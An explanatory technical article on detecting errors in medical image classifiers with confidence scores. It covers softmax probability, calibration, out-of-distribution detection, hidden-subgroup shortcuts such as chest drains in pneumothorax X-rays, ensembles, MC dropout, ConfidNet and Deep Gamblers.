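# Confidence-based failure detection in medical image classifiers: what the benchmarks show

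## How a confidence score flags a doubtful prediction

A medical image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort chest X-rays into "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", or photographs of the retina into stages of diabetic eye disease. All classifiers make mistakes, and failure detection tries to catch them as they happen. It gives each prediction a confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. A clinician reviews the predictions with low scores, and the rest are accepted. Failure detection matters most where nobody would otherwise look at every image, as in automated triage.

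### From an image to a probability

The network first reduces the image to a long list of numbers, its features. The last layer then takes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is hard to read on its own. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

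$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the simplest confidence score and requires no extra computation.

Suppose a network checks a chest X-ray for a pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air in the space around the lung. It produces a logit of 0.2 for "pneumothorax" and 1.2 for "no pneumothorax". The exponentials are about 1.22 and 3.32, so the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. The prediction is "no pneumothorax", with an MSP of 0.73. If the second logit were 3.2, the MSP would be 0.95.

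That jump is typical. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) traced many overconfident predictions to the fast-growing exponential function. Small additions to the logits change the probabilities substantially, and an even split between classes is rare even for inputs that belong to no class. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average probability of the chosen digit was 91%.

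### Accepting and referring

To act on the score, the hospital needs a threshold, usually written τ. If the score is at least τ, the system accepts the prediction. Otherwise it withholds the prediction and refers the case. With τ at 0.8, the X-ray with an MSP of 0.73 goes to a radiologist, and the same film with an MSP of 0.95 does not. Since the prediction itself may be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

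| | Score at or above τ: accepted | Score below τ: referred |
|---|---|---|
| **"No pneumothorax" is right** | A correct report goes out without review | False alarm: a radiologist spends time confirming a correct answer |
| **"No pneumothorax" is wrong** | Silent failure: a patient with a collapsed lung gets a negative report | The radiologist has a chance to correct the error |

At the moment of decision, only the score is available to tell the two rows apart. Referring a case does not guarantee that an error will be caught. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) cites evidence that wrong model predictions can mislead even expert readers.

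Failure detection is meant to empty the bottom-left cell. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, describe these silent failures as cases where both the classifier and its confidence score fail. They count a silent failure as a false negative (a failure that the score did not detect). In the equations of Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, the same event is a false positive (a wrong prediction that passed as right), even though the two papers share authors.

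Developers normally choose the threshold τ using held-out images with known answers. Jaeger and colleagues describe two kinds of target. Developers can refer a fixed share of cases, such as 20%, or refer enough that errors make up at most 5% of the remaining cases. A recent prostate cancer study, *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, used a threshold of 0.8, chosen after repeated experiments. Its classifier was right on about 79% of 2,303 MRI images. With the threshold at 0.8, the system accepted 1,861 images and rejected 442, about one in five.

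A stricter threshold raises accuracy on the cases a model keeps, but it can mean referring most cases to a clinician. *MedJev* (2026), a vision-language model for medical images, was 62.33% accurate over all 36,286 test cases and 92.67% accurate on the 14.4% where it was most confident. To reach that higher accuracy, a clinic would have to refer about six in seven cases. About 380 of the roughly 5,200 cases it kept would still be silent failures, wrong but not flagged.

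### Calibration is a different question

An MSP of 0.95 means "95% likely to be right" only if the classifier is calibrated. By the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The paper found that modern networks are usually poorly calibrated and tend to be overconfident. This seems to be partly because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study on everyday images, still found overconfidence, with a mean MSP of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4% on one set of 1,000 pictures.

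However, only the order of the scores matters when deciding which predictions to accept and which to refer. Bernhardt and colleagues show this by simulating two models that make identical predictions on 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence score is its true probability of being right. The second model's score is that probability squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1, so every prediction looks nearly certain. The calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Yet the scores separate right from wrong predictions equally well, because squeezing them doesn't change their order. The hospital would just need a higher threshold for the second model.

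Conversely, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which cases need a radiologist.

This is also why the softmax baseline can work even though its scores are inflated. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, wrong predictions had an average MSP of 86%, but a randomly chosen correct prediction scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes, the correct prediction scored higher 87% of the time.

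Calibration still matters when a clinician reads the score itself or a guideline refers to "risk above 0.8", because the score must then match the observed frequency. A system that only sorts cases into two groups doesn't need calibration. Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct calibration, divides all the logits by one constant. In a two-class problem like the X-ray above, this cannot change which cases fall into the lowest-scoring fifth, because the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, and temperature scaling divides every gap by the same constant.

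### So is spotting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection identifies images that differ from the training data. Classifiers tend to fail on such images, but a good out-of-distribution detector can still be a poor failure detector. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the classifier reads its films correctly. An out-of-distribution detector that flags every film is working as intended, but it fills the radiologist's worklist with false alarms. Now suppose the old machine produces a film with a faint pneumothorax that the classifier misses. The film resembles the training data, so the detector should not flag it, and the error goes undetected.

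Jaeger and colleagues argue that much of the research on out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch a classifier's errors but measures something else. Detecting out-of-distribution images is the same as catching errors only when the images belong to none of the classifier's classes, because then any answer is wrong. For other images, the size of the difference from the training data is a poor guide to whether the classifier will be wrong. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that detectors based on feature distances find stark outliers but struggle with subtle variations in how a machine acquired the image, which can still degrade performance.

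Conversely, a score built to find difficult cases may miss irrelevant images. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) gave 49,101 ordinary photographs to networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks' uncertainty was somewhat higher on these photographs than on retinal images, but the difference was obscured because many retinal images were hard to grade and also had high uncertainty. A separate network, trained to reconstruct the classifier's features, clearly distinguished the photographs from the retinal images.

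### Where the errors come from

A classifier can fail even on images from the same hospitals, machines and patients as its training data, perhaps because an image holds too little evidence or because the model fits poorly. Bernhardt and colleagues concentrate on these hard in-domain cases because they expect most inputs in most deployments to be in-domain.

Other errors follow a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use. Bungert and colleagues distinguish three forms. Image corruption includes noise, motion blur and changes in brightness. In one of their examples, brightening a photograph of a malignant skin lesion made the skin look smoother and the lesion look benign. An acquisition shift occurs when images come from a new clinical site with different scanners and protocols. A manifestation shift occurs when images show a variant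 of the disease that was absent from the training data. Bungert and colleagues simulate this shift by excluding whole subtypes from the training data, such as actinic keratosis among the skin lesions, and then testing on them.

Class labels can also conceal failures. A class such as "lung cancer" includes solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, warn that a classifier can do badly on one such hidden subgroup while its overall accuracy looks excellent, because the larger subgroups dominate the average. A hidden subgroup can be hard because it is rare or visually subtle, or because the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

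Pneumothorax shows how shortcuts and hidden subgroups are related. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is plainly visible on an X-ray. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, most of the films labelled "pneumothorax" came from patients who already had a drain. A network can therefore score well by using the drain as a shortcut, and the patients without one are the hidden subgroup.

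Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem when a radiologist reviewed a network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. They then labelled the test films by hand and found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of diseased from healthy, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Later work fits this pattern. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that the classifier CheXNet detected pneumothorax poorly when no tube was in place, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) links much of a performance gap between men and women to the same reliance on drains.

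The network tends to miss untreated pneumothoraces. These are the more important ones to catch, because they can kill, whereas a patient with a chest drain has already been diagnosed and treated. A confidence score may not flag these misses. If the network has in effect learned to detect drains, it may predict "no pneumothorax" with a high maximum softmax probability (MSP) when an X-ray shows no drain.

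### From the softmax baseline to medical benchmarks

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP in 2016 as a baseline. They tested it on images, text and speech, and treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

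A year later, Leibig and colleagues applied referral to deep networks for diabetic eye disease. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures uncertainty by the spread of the outputs. When they referred the most uncertain 20% of images, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%, compared with 87% when they referred images at random. The uncertain cases also made clinical sense, since at one threshold nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the images kept.

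Plain softmax did badly in that study. For mild disease, using it to refer up to about 30% of cases was worse than choosing them at random. This seems inconsistent with later results, perhaps partly because Leibig and colleagues compared the methods by how well the network separated diseased from healthy eyes among the cases it kept, rather than by how well each score ranked errors.

Many groups then developed their own methods. Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, reviewed 22 medical studies from 2016 to 2021 and found that Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of networks were the most common choices. The studies often could not be compared because they reported different metrics, even in two papers by the same group. Bernhardt and colleagues made the first broad medical comparison in 2022 and found that none of the more advanced scores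 they tried consistently beat the softmax baseline. In October 2026, Shin and Kim, in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still called the MSP the canonical baseline for predicting failures.

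## Scores computed from the classifier's own predictions

Most alternatives to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) also use the softmax output. Some combine the class probabilities from a single forward pass (one run of the network) in a different way. Others run the network many times, or run several networks, and either average the predictions or measure how much they differ.

### Scores from a single pass

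The MSP uses only the largest class probability. Predictive entropy uses all of them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Higher entropy means less confidence, so the confidence score is the negative entropy.

The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. It is small when the top two classes have similar probabilities, however little probability the remaining classes have.

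Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed a score based on the squares of the probabilities:

$$D = \frac{1-g}{g}, \qquad g = \sum_k p_k^2$$

*g* is the chance that two labels match when drawn at random from the network's probabilities. *D* is therefore the odds that they differ, and like entropy, it rises with uncertainty.

For the chest X-ray with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the entropy is 0.58 nats, the margin is 0.46 and *D* is 0.65. For the one with 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy drops to 0.20, the margin rises to 0.90 and *D* drops to 0.10.

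The reasoning behind DOCTOR starts from an ideal detector that knows the true probability of every class for every image. Granese and colleagues show that the best such detector refers a case whenever the true probability of an error, $P_e$, exceeds some limit. In practice nobody knows $P_e$, but *g* gives bounds on it:

$$1-\sqrt{g}-\Delta \;\le\; P_e \;\le\; 1-g+\Delta$$

The term Δ grows with the distance between the softmax probabilities and the true ones, and is zero if they match. Without Δ, the bounds for the first X-ray are 0.22 and 0.39. The MSP also gives an estimate of the error probability, here 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which always falls between these two bounds.

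If the softmax probabilities were exactly right, 1 − MSP would be the true probability of an error, and no other score could rank the cases better. DOCTOR can help only because real softmax probabilities are wrong and the smaller ones may hold information about errors that the maximum leaves out. Granese and colleagues define a second version, (1 − MSP)/MSP, which falls as the MSP rises and so puts cases in the same order as the MSP.

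With three or more classes, the scores can disagree. Suppose a network sorts breast ultrasound scans into benign, malignant and normal, and predicts "benign" for both of these scans:

| | Benign | Malignant | Normal | MSP | Margin | Entropy | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.59 |
| Scan 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 1.04 |

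Scan 1 is the safer prediction according to the MSP and the margin, but Scan 2 is safer according to entropy and DOCTOR, because the network assigns almost no probability to "normal" for that scan. This is informative about the scan, but it hardly helps to decide whether "benign" is right, since benign and malignant still have nearly equal probabilities.

Such disagreements may not matter much over a whole test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel also scored each prediction by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an even split between the classes. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In this case it equals a constant minus the entropy, so it ranks cases just as entropy does. Its results were highly correlated with those of the MSP.

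### With two classes, the scores are the same

Many medical tasks have only two classes, and there the choice between these four scores makes no difference. If the larger probability is *m*, the other must be 1 − *m*, so every score depends on *m* alone:

$$\text{margin} = 2m-1, \qquad H = -m\log m-(1-m)\log(1-m), \qquad D = \frac{2m(1-m)}{1-2m(1-m)}$$

As *m* rises steadily from 0.5 to 1, the margin increases, while entropy and *D* decrease. All four scores therefore rank the cases in the same order of confidence, and only the threshold τ differs. For example, accepting cases with an MSP of at least 0.8 is the same as accepting those with a margin of at least 0.6, an entropy of at most 0.50 nats or a *D* of at most 0.47.

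Published results support this. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores on a collection of more than 242,000 retinal photographs. It covered three eye diseases, each as a two-class task, and three versions of the classifier. In all nine combinations, the MSP and entropy had the same error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all possible shares of cases accepted. A two-class benchmark that lists the MSP and entropy as separate methods is comparing two equivalent scores.

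The word "baseline" can also mislead, because papers use it for different scores. Bernhardt and colleagues use it for the softmax confidence of the predicted class, while Jebeli and colleagues use it in their tables for ranking images by the predicted probability that the patient is healthy. That ranking puts the most certain disease predictions at the bottom, so it doesn't measure confidence, and outperforming it is little evidence that a method detects failures well.

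### When the decision threshold moves

The equivalence assumes that the classifier predicts the most probable class, which in a two-class task means predicting "disease" when the disease probability is above 0.5. Screening programmes often choose a different decision threshold, because missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm. This threshold determines what the classifier predicts and is separate from τ, which determines whether a clinician checks the prediction.

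Suppose the decision threshold is 0.3. An image with a disease probability of 0.40 now gets the prediction "disease", even though the network gives "no disease" a probability of 0.60. The MSP is 0.60, but the probability of the class that the classifier actually reports is 0.40. The two scores no longer agree:

| Disease probability | Prediction | MSP | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
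| 0.10 | No disease | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.29 | No disease | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.31 | Disease | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | Disease | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | Disease | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The MSP decreases from the top of the table to the bottom, but the probability of the predicted class ranks the last three images in the opposite order. Entropy, the margin and DOCTOR rank the images in the same order as the MSP because they depend only on the two probabilities, not on which class the classifier predicts.

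If the softmax probabilities are accurate, the probability of the predicted class is the better measure of whether the prediction is right. A "disease" prediction with a probability of 0.31 will be correct 31% of the time, whatever its MSP. But every "no disease" prediction in the example scores above 0.7 on this measure, so if τ is 0.7 or lower, the system refers only patients the classifier has already called diseased. It never refers patients whose disease the classifier missed, and missed disease is the error that the lower decision threshold was supposed to prevent.

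Bernhardt and colleagues set the decision threshold for their two-class tasks (pneumonia on chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease) so that the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the negative validation images. Their baseline score was the probability of the predicted class, which they noted equals the MSP in two-class tasks only when the threshold is 0.5. For the same reason, they left an entropy-based score out of those two tasks.

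### Running the classifier many times

A single pass through the network uses one set of weights, the numbers learned in training. Other weights might fit the training data equally well and give a different answer. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the problem with an input far from the training data. One set of weights assigns it to a class with a probability of 1, even though the training data barely constrain the network's output for that input.

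The methods in this group collect several sets of probabilities for the same image, $p_1, \dots, p_M$, and average them:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$$

They differ in where the sets of probabilities come from.

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) gets several predictions for the same image from one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from memorising its training images. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but MC dropout leaves it on, so the prediction varies from pass to pass. Gal and Ghahramani showed that averaging these predictions approximates Bayesian inference, which would average over every possible set of network weights according to how plausible each set is given the training data.

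"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested a network on 12 rotations of a handwritten 1, running each image 100 times with dropout on. The network read the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7. For the two images it read as a 5, the softmax values for the competing digits varied so much between passes that a high probability from any one pass would have been little evidence that the prediction was right.

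MC dropout needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout. Otherwise, developers have to add dropout and retrain the network. The computation grows with the number of passes, though the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average. Bernhardt and colleagues used 10 and saw no notable improvement with more, while Jebeli and colleagues used 50.

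A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train every network on all the data, so the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the training examples. An older method, bagging, trains each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse.

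Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default, which takes roughly five times the training, storage and computation per image. Their averaged prediction is usually more accurate than a single network's. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but using ten only reduced it to 18.7%. An ensemble therefore changes both which predictions are wrong and how confident they are, which complicates any comparison with the MSP of a single network.

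Some ensembles need much less computation. Jebeli and colleagues kept one large pretrained network fixed and trained five small final layers on top. All five use the same features, so only the last step has to run five times. *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), also trains only the final layers where necessary, so that readers can run every exercise on free hardware.

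Test-time augmentation changes the image instead of the network. The program makes several altered copies of the image, for example by flipping, cropping or slightly recolouring it, and averages the network's predictions for them. This requires no extra training, but each copy needs its own pass through the network, and Jebeli and colleagues used 20 copies. The method tests how much the prediction depends on details that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, but not whether other weights would have given a different answer.

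SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) and the Laplace approximation both start from one trained model and use other weights close to that model's. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, SWAG tracks the weights as they change during training and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to them. It then draws new sets of weights from that distribution and averages the resulting predictions. SWAG needs a special training run and, in their benchmark, 10 passes per image.

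After training, the Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian distribution on the final weights and sets its width by the curvature of the training objective at that point. The more a small change to a weight would worsen the fit, the more tightly the data constrain that weight and the narrower the distribution is. Bernhardt and colleagues applied the method only to the last layer. They list it as needing a fitting step after training but no extra time per image.

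The table summarises the costs, with the settings from these two benchmarks:

| Method | Extra training | Passes per image | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy, margin, DOCTOR | None | 1 | Nothing |
| MC dropout | None if the network already has dropout | 10 or 50 | Which units are off |
| Deep ensemble | A separate network, or at least a separate final layer, for each member | 3 or 5 | The trained weights |
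| Test-time augmentation | None | 20 | The image |
| SWAG | A special training run | 10 | Weights near one solution |
| Laplace approximation | A fitting step afterwards | No added time | Last-layer weights near one solution |

### Average confidence or disagreement

A program can turn several sets of probabilities into a score in two ways. It can average them and take the MSP or entropy of the average, as it would for a single network. Or it can measure how much the members (the individual passes or networks) disagree. The simplest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities.

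Papers often use one name for different scores, as two benchmarks did with "MC dropout". Bernhardt and colleagues used the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction and, in tasks with more than two classes, also its entropy. Jebeli and colleagues used the standard deviation across passes. A result for one of these scores therefore does not carry over to the others.

Entropy shows how the two are related. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total entropy, and it splits exactly into two parts:

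$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected member entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected member entropy measures how unsure the individual members are on average. The mutual information is the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from their mean prediction. It is zero when all the members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues sum these divergences without dividing by the number of members, *M*, so their measure of disagreement is *M* times the mutual information.

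To see the difference, take an ensemble of three networks and two images:

| | Disease probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Expected member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

For image A, every network's prediction is moderately uncertain. For image B, two networks give disease a probability close to 1, and the third gives it a low probability. The average probability of disease is 0.70 for both images, so the MSP, entropy, margin and DOCTOR scores of the averaged prediction are the same. The mutual information is higher for image B because the networks disagree more.

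Mutual information is not necessarily the better confidence score. If the averages are accurate, the prediction "disease" has a 30% chance of being wrong for both images, so both should have the same priority for referral. Suppose all three networks give a third image, C, a disease probability of 0.50. On the same assumption, the prediction for image C has a 50% chance of being wrong, but its mutual information is zero because the networks agree perfectly. A system that ranked images by mutual information alone would refer image C among the last.

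Disagreement between the networks is only part of what makes a prediction likely to be wrong. In the retinal benchmark of Jebeli and colleagues, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, did worse than total entropy in all nine combinations of disease and classifier. Mutual information may be more useful for working out why a prediction is doubtful. If the networks are individually unsure, the image may be ambiguous, and a clearer one could help. If they are confident but disagree, training on more images like it might resolve the disagreement.

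Researchers often call the first kind of doubt aleatoric (it comes from the data) and the second epistemic (it comes from the model's lack of knowledge). Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, describe a dispute about whether mutual information measures lack of knowledge. They use the example of a coin that may be biased. One could say that we know least when every degree of bias is equally plausible, but mutual information is then only 0.19 nats. It is highest, at 0.69 nats, when we are sure that the coin always lands the same way and have no idea which.

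The two parts also limit each other. Total entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats in a two-class task, so mutual information must be low when the members' individual predictions are very uncertain. Low mutual information can therefore mean either that the networks confidently predict the same class or that they all assign similar probabilities to both classes.

### Where these scores break down

Every multi-pass method relies on some source of variation, and its disagreement score fails when that variation is too small or of the wrong kind.

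With MC dropout, predictions can be almost identical from pass to pass if few units are switched off. Suppose 500 features contribute equally to a gap of 3 between the two logits, which gives a probability of 0.95. If dropout removes 10% of the features at random and scales up the rest, the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.04, and the probability changes by about 0.002 from pass to pass. With 50% dropout, it changes by about 0.006. Real features contribute unequally, and some favor opposite classes, so the variation is larger. But it still depends on the dropout rate, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

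Training can adapt to the dropout rate, so a higher rate does not always produce more variation in the predictions. When Gal and Ghahramani trained networks to predict a continuous quantity, a rate of 10% produced less variation than 20% early in training, but almost the same amount by the end. The type of unit in the network also mattered. Far from the training data, the uncertainty kept growing with one common type and levelled off with another.

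MC dropout can also produce confident but wrong predictions on unfamiliar images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, so every prediction was wrong. With MC dropout, some of these predictions were still very confident. The entropy of a deep ensemble's predictions rose much faster as they added networks, which made it a better indicator that the images were unfamiliar.

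Test-time augmentation can damage the prediction itself if the alterations are too strong. In Jebeli and colleagues' tests on age-related macular degeneration, averaging predictions over altered copies of an image made one of the classifiers clearly worse at separating diseased from healthy eyes. If the alterations are mild and the network was trained on the same kinds, training may have made it insensitive to them, in which case its predictions will hardly vary.

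SWAG and the Laplace approximation use only weights near one solution, so they can miss a quite different solution that fits the training data just as well. Separately trained networks are more likely to find it, which is one reason to train a full ensemble despite the extra computation.

However, training networks separately doesn't make their errors independent. If the members' errors have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

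$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

Adding networks shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.8, five networks reduce the variance by 16%, and the reduction can't exceed 20% however many networks are added. Ensemble members usually have the same architecture, training images and labels, so a high correlation is plausible. Five final layers on top of one fixed network have even more in common, since none of them can recover information that the fixed network has discarded.

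When the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, their disagreement is low and the prediction appears safe. In the experiment with letters, the ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks trained on the same chest X-rays could all learn to identify pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it, and would then all classify a patient with an untreated pneumothorax as healthy.

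## Scores that are trained or that compare internal features

The scores in the previous section all start from the class probabilities, which the classifier's last layer computes from several hundred features. That step may discard information about likely errors. Some researchers try to recover it by training a network to estimate whether a prediction is right. Others compare an image's features with those of the training images, or check how well the features preserve the image.

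| Method | What needs training | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | A small network added to the finished classifier | Estimated probability of the true class |
| Deep Gamblers | The whole classifier, with one extra output | Probability held back from all the classes |
| Confidence branch | The whole classifier, with an extra branch | Estimated ability to answer without a hint |
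| TrustScore | Nothing | Distance to other classes relative to the predicted class |
| DUQ | The whole classifier, with a different last layer | Closeness to the nearest class centre |
| egRUE | A decoder that rebuilds the image from its features | Rebuilding error in the parts that matter to the prediction |

### ConfidNet: estimating the probability of the true class

When a classifier is wrong, its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of a wrong class. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, propose instead using the true class probability, which is the softmax probability of the correct class. It equals the MSP when the prediction is correct and is lower when the prediction is wrong.

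Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray "no pneumothorax" with an MSP of 0.95. The MSP is the same whether or not the lung has collapsed, but the true class probability is 0.95 if the lung is healthy and 0.05 if it has collapsed.

A true class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is right, and one below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, guarantees that it is wrong. With two classes the limits coincide, so the separation is perfect. But this is only because the number depends on the correct answer, which nobody has for a new patient. ConfidNet has to estimate it:

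1. Developers train the classifier as usual and then freeze its weights.
2. They run labelled images through it, recording each image's features and the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.
3. They train a small network, five layers deep in the original paper, to predict this probability from the features. Training minimises the squared difference between the two.
4. Optionally, they copy the layers that produce the features and adjust the copy to improve the confidence estimate. The original classifier still makes the predictions, so its accuracy doesn't change.
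5. For a new image, the small network's output, between 0 and 1, is the confidence score.

Corbière and colleagues show the effect on two photographs of house numbers. The classifier misread one, which had an MSP of 0.596 and a ConfidNet score of 0.449. It read the other correctly, with an MSP of 0.816 and a ConfidNet score of 0.894. ConfidNet widened the gap, but the MSP was already higher for the correct prediction. The entropy from MC dropout was almost identical for the two images, so it failed to separate them.

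There is a limit to what ConfidNet can add. Minimising the squared difference makes the network predict the average true class probability of images with similar features. If the classifier's softmax probabilities were exactly right, this average would be

$$\sum_k p_k \times p_k = \sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is the quantity *g* in DOCTOR. With two classes, *g* ranks cases exactly as the MSP does. ConfidNet can therefore improve on the MSP in a two-class task only if the softmax probabilities are wrong in a way that the features reveal.

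It also needs errors to learn from, and a large network may make very few on its own training images. Corbière and colleagues tried setting aside 10% of the data and training the score on those held-out images instead, but this often made the results worse. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is high when the lowest-scoring cases are mostly real errors. On handwritten digits, this area fell from 57% to 33% with one of the classifiers. That classifier was over 97% accurate on both the training and held-out images, so the smaller held-out set didn't contain more errors in total. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 96% on the training images and only 66% on the held-out ones, the result improved very slightly.

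Medical datasets can be much smaller. The breast ultrasound dataset in the benchmark by Bernhardt and colleagues has 780 images, and they held out 10% for validation. At its test accuracy of 74%, the classifier would misclassify about 20 of those 78 images.

The shortage of errors may also explain why ConfidNet predicts a probability rather than just "right" or "wrong", a simpler target that did worse in the original experiments. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the probability gives more detailed information about each image, which helps when errors are rare. In that paper's five-run comparison on CIFAR-10, a correct prediction scored higher than a wrong one 92.1% of the time with ConfidNet and 91.2% with the MSP.

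### Deep Gamblers: an output for holding back

ConfidNet works with a finished classifier. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier and its confidence score together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a bet. The network has one output for each class and an extra "reserve" output, and softmax makes them all add up to one. The class outputs are stakes, and the reserve is money that the gambler keeps. A winning stake pays *o* times its value, so the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is

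$$L = -\log(o\,p_y + r)$$

where $p_y$ is the stake on the true class and *r* is the reserve. With a payoff of 1.5, a gambler who stakes 0.7 on "no pneumothorax" and keeps 0.3 ends up with 1.35 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. A large reserve limits the loss on doubtful images but gives up some of the winnings on easy ones. After training, a high reserve means low confidence.

The payoff must be between 1 and the number of classes. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the best strategy is never to bet. Above the number of classes, betting equally on every class always makes a profit, so there is no reason to keep a reserve. For a two-class medical task, the payoff must therefore be between 1 and 2.

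If the network knew the true probabilities, the best reserve in a two-class task would follow directly from the probability *q* of the likelier class:

$$r = \frac{o\,(1-q)}{o-1}, \quad \text{up to a maximum of 1}$$

With a payoff of 1.5, the reserve is 0.3 when *q* is 0.9, 0.6 when *q* is 0.8, and 1 when *q* is 0.67 or lower. The reserve ranks cases in the same order as the MSP, except that the most doubtful cases are all tied at 1.

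Liu and colleagues recognise that the ideal reserve can be calculated without training a network for it. They argue that the real benefit of the loss is that it leads the network to learn better features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an error rate of 6.1% over all images, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary network. At 90% coverage, meaning that the system accepts the 90% of images with the highest confidence, the rates were 2.2% for Deep Gamblers and 2.9% for the MSP. As with ensembles, part of that difference may come from the more accurate classifier. At 70% coverage, the two methods were practically equal.

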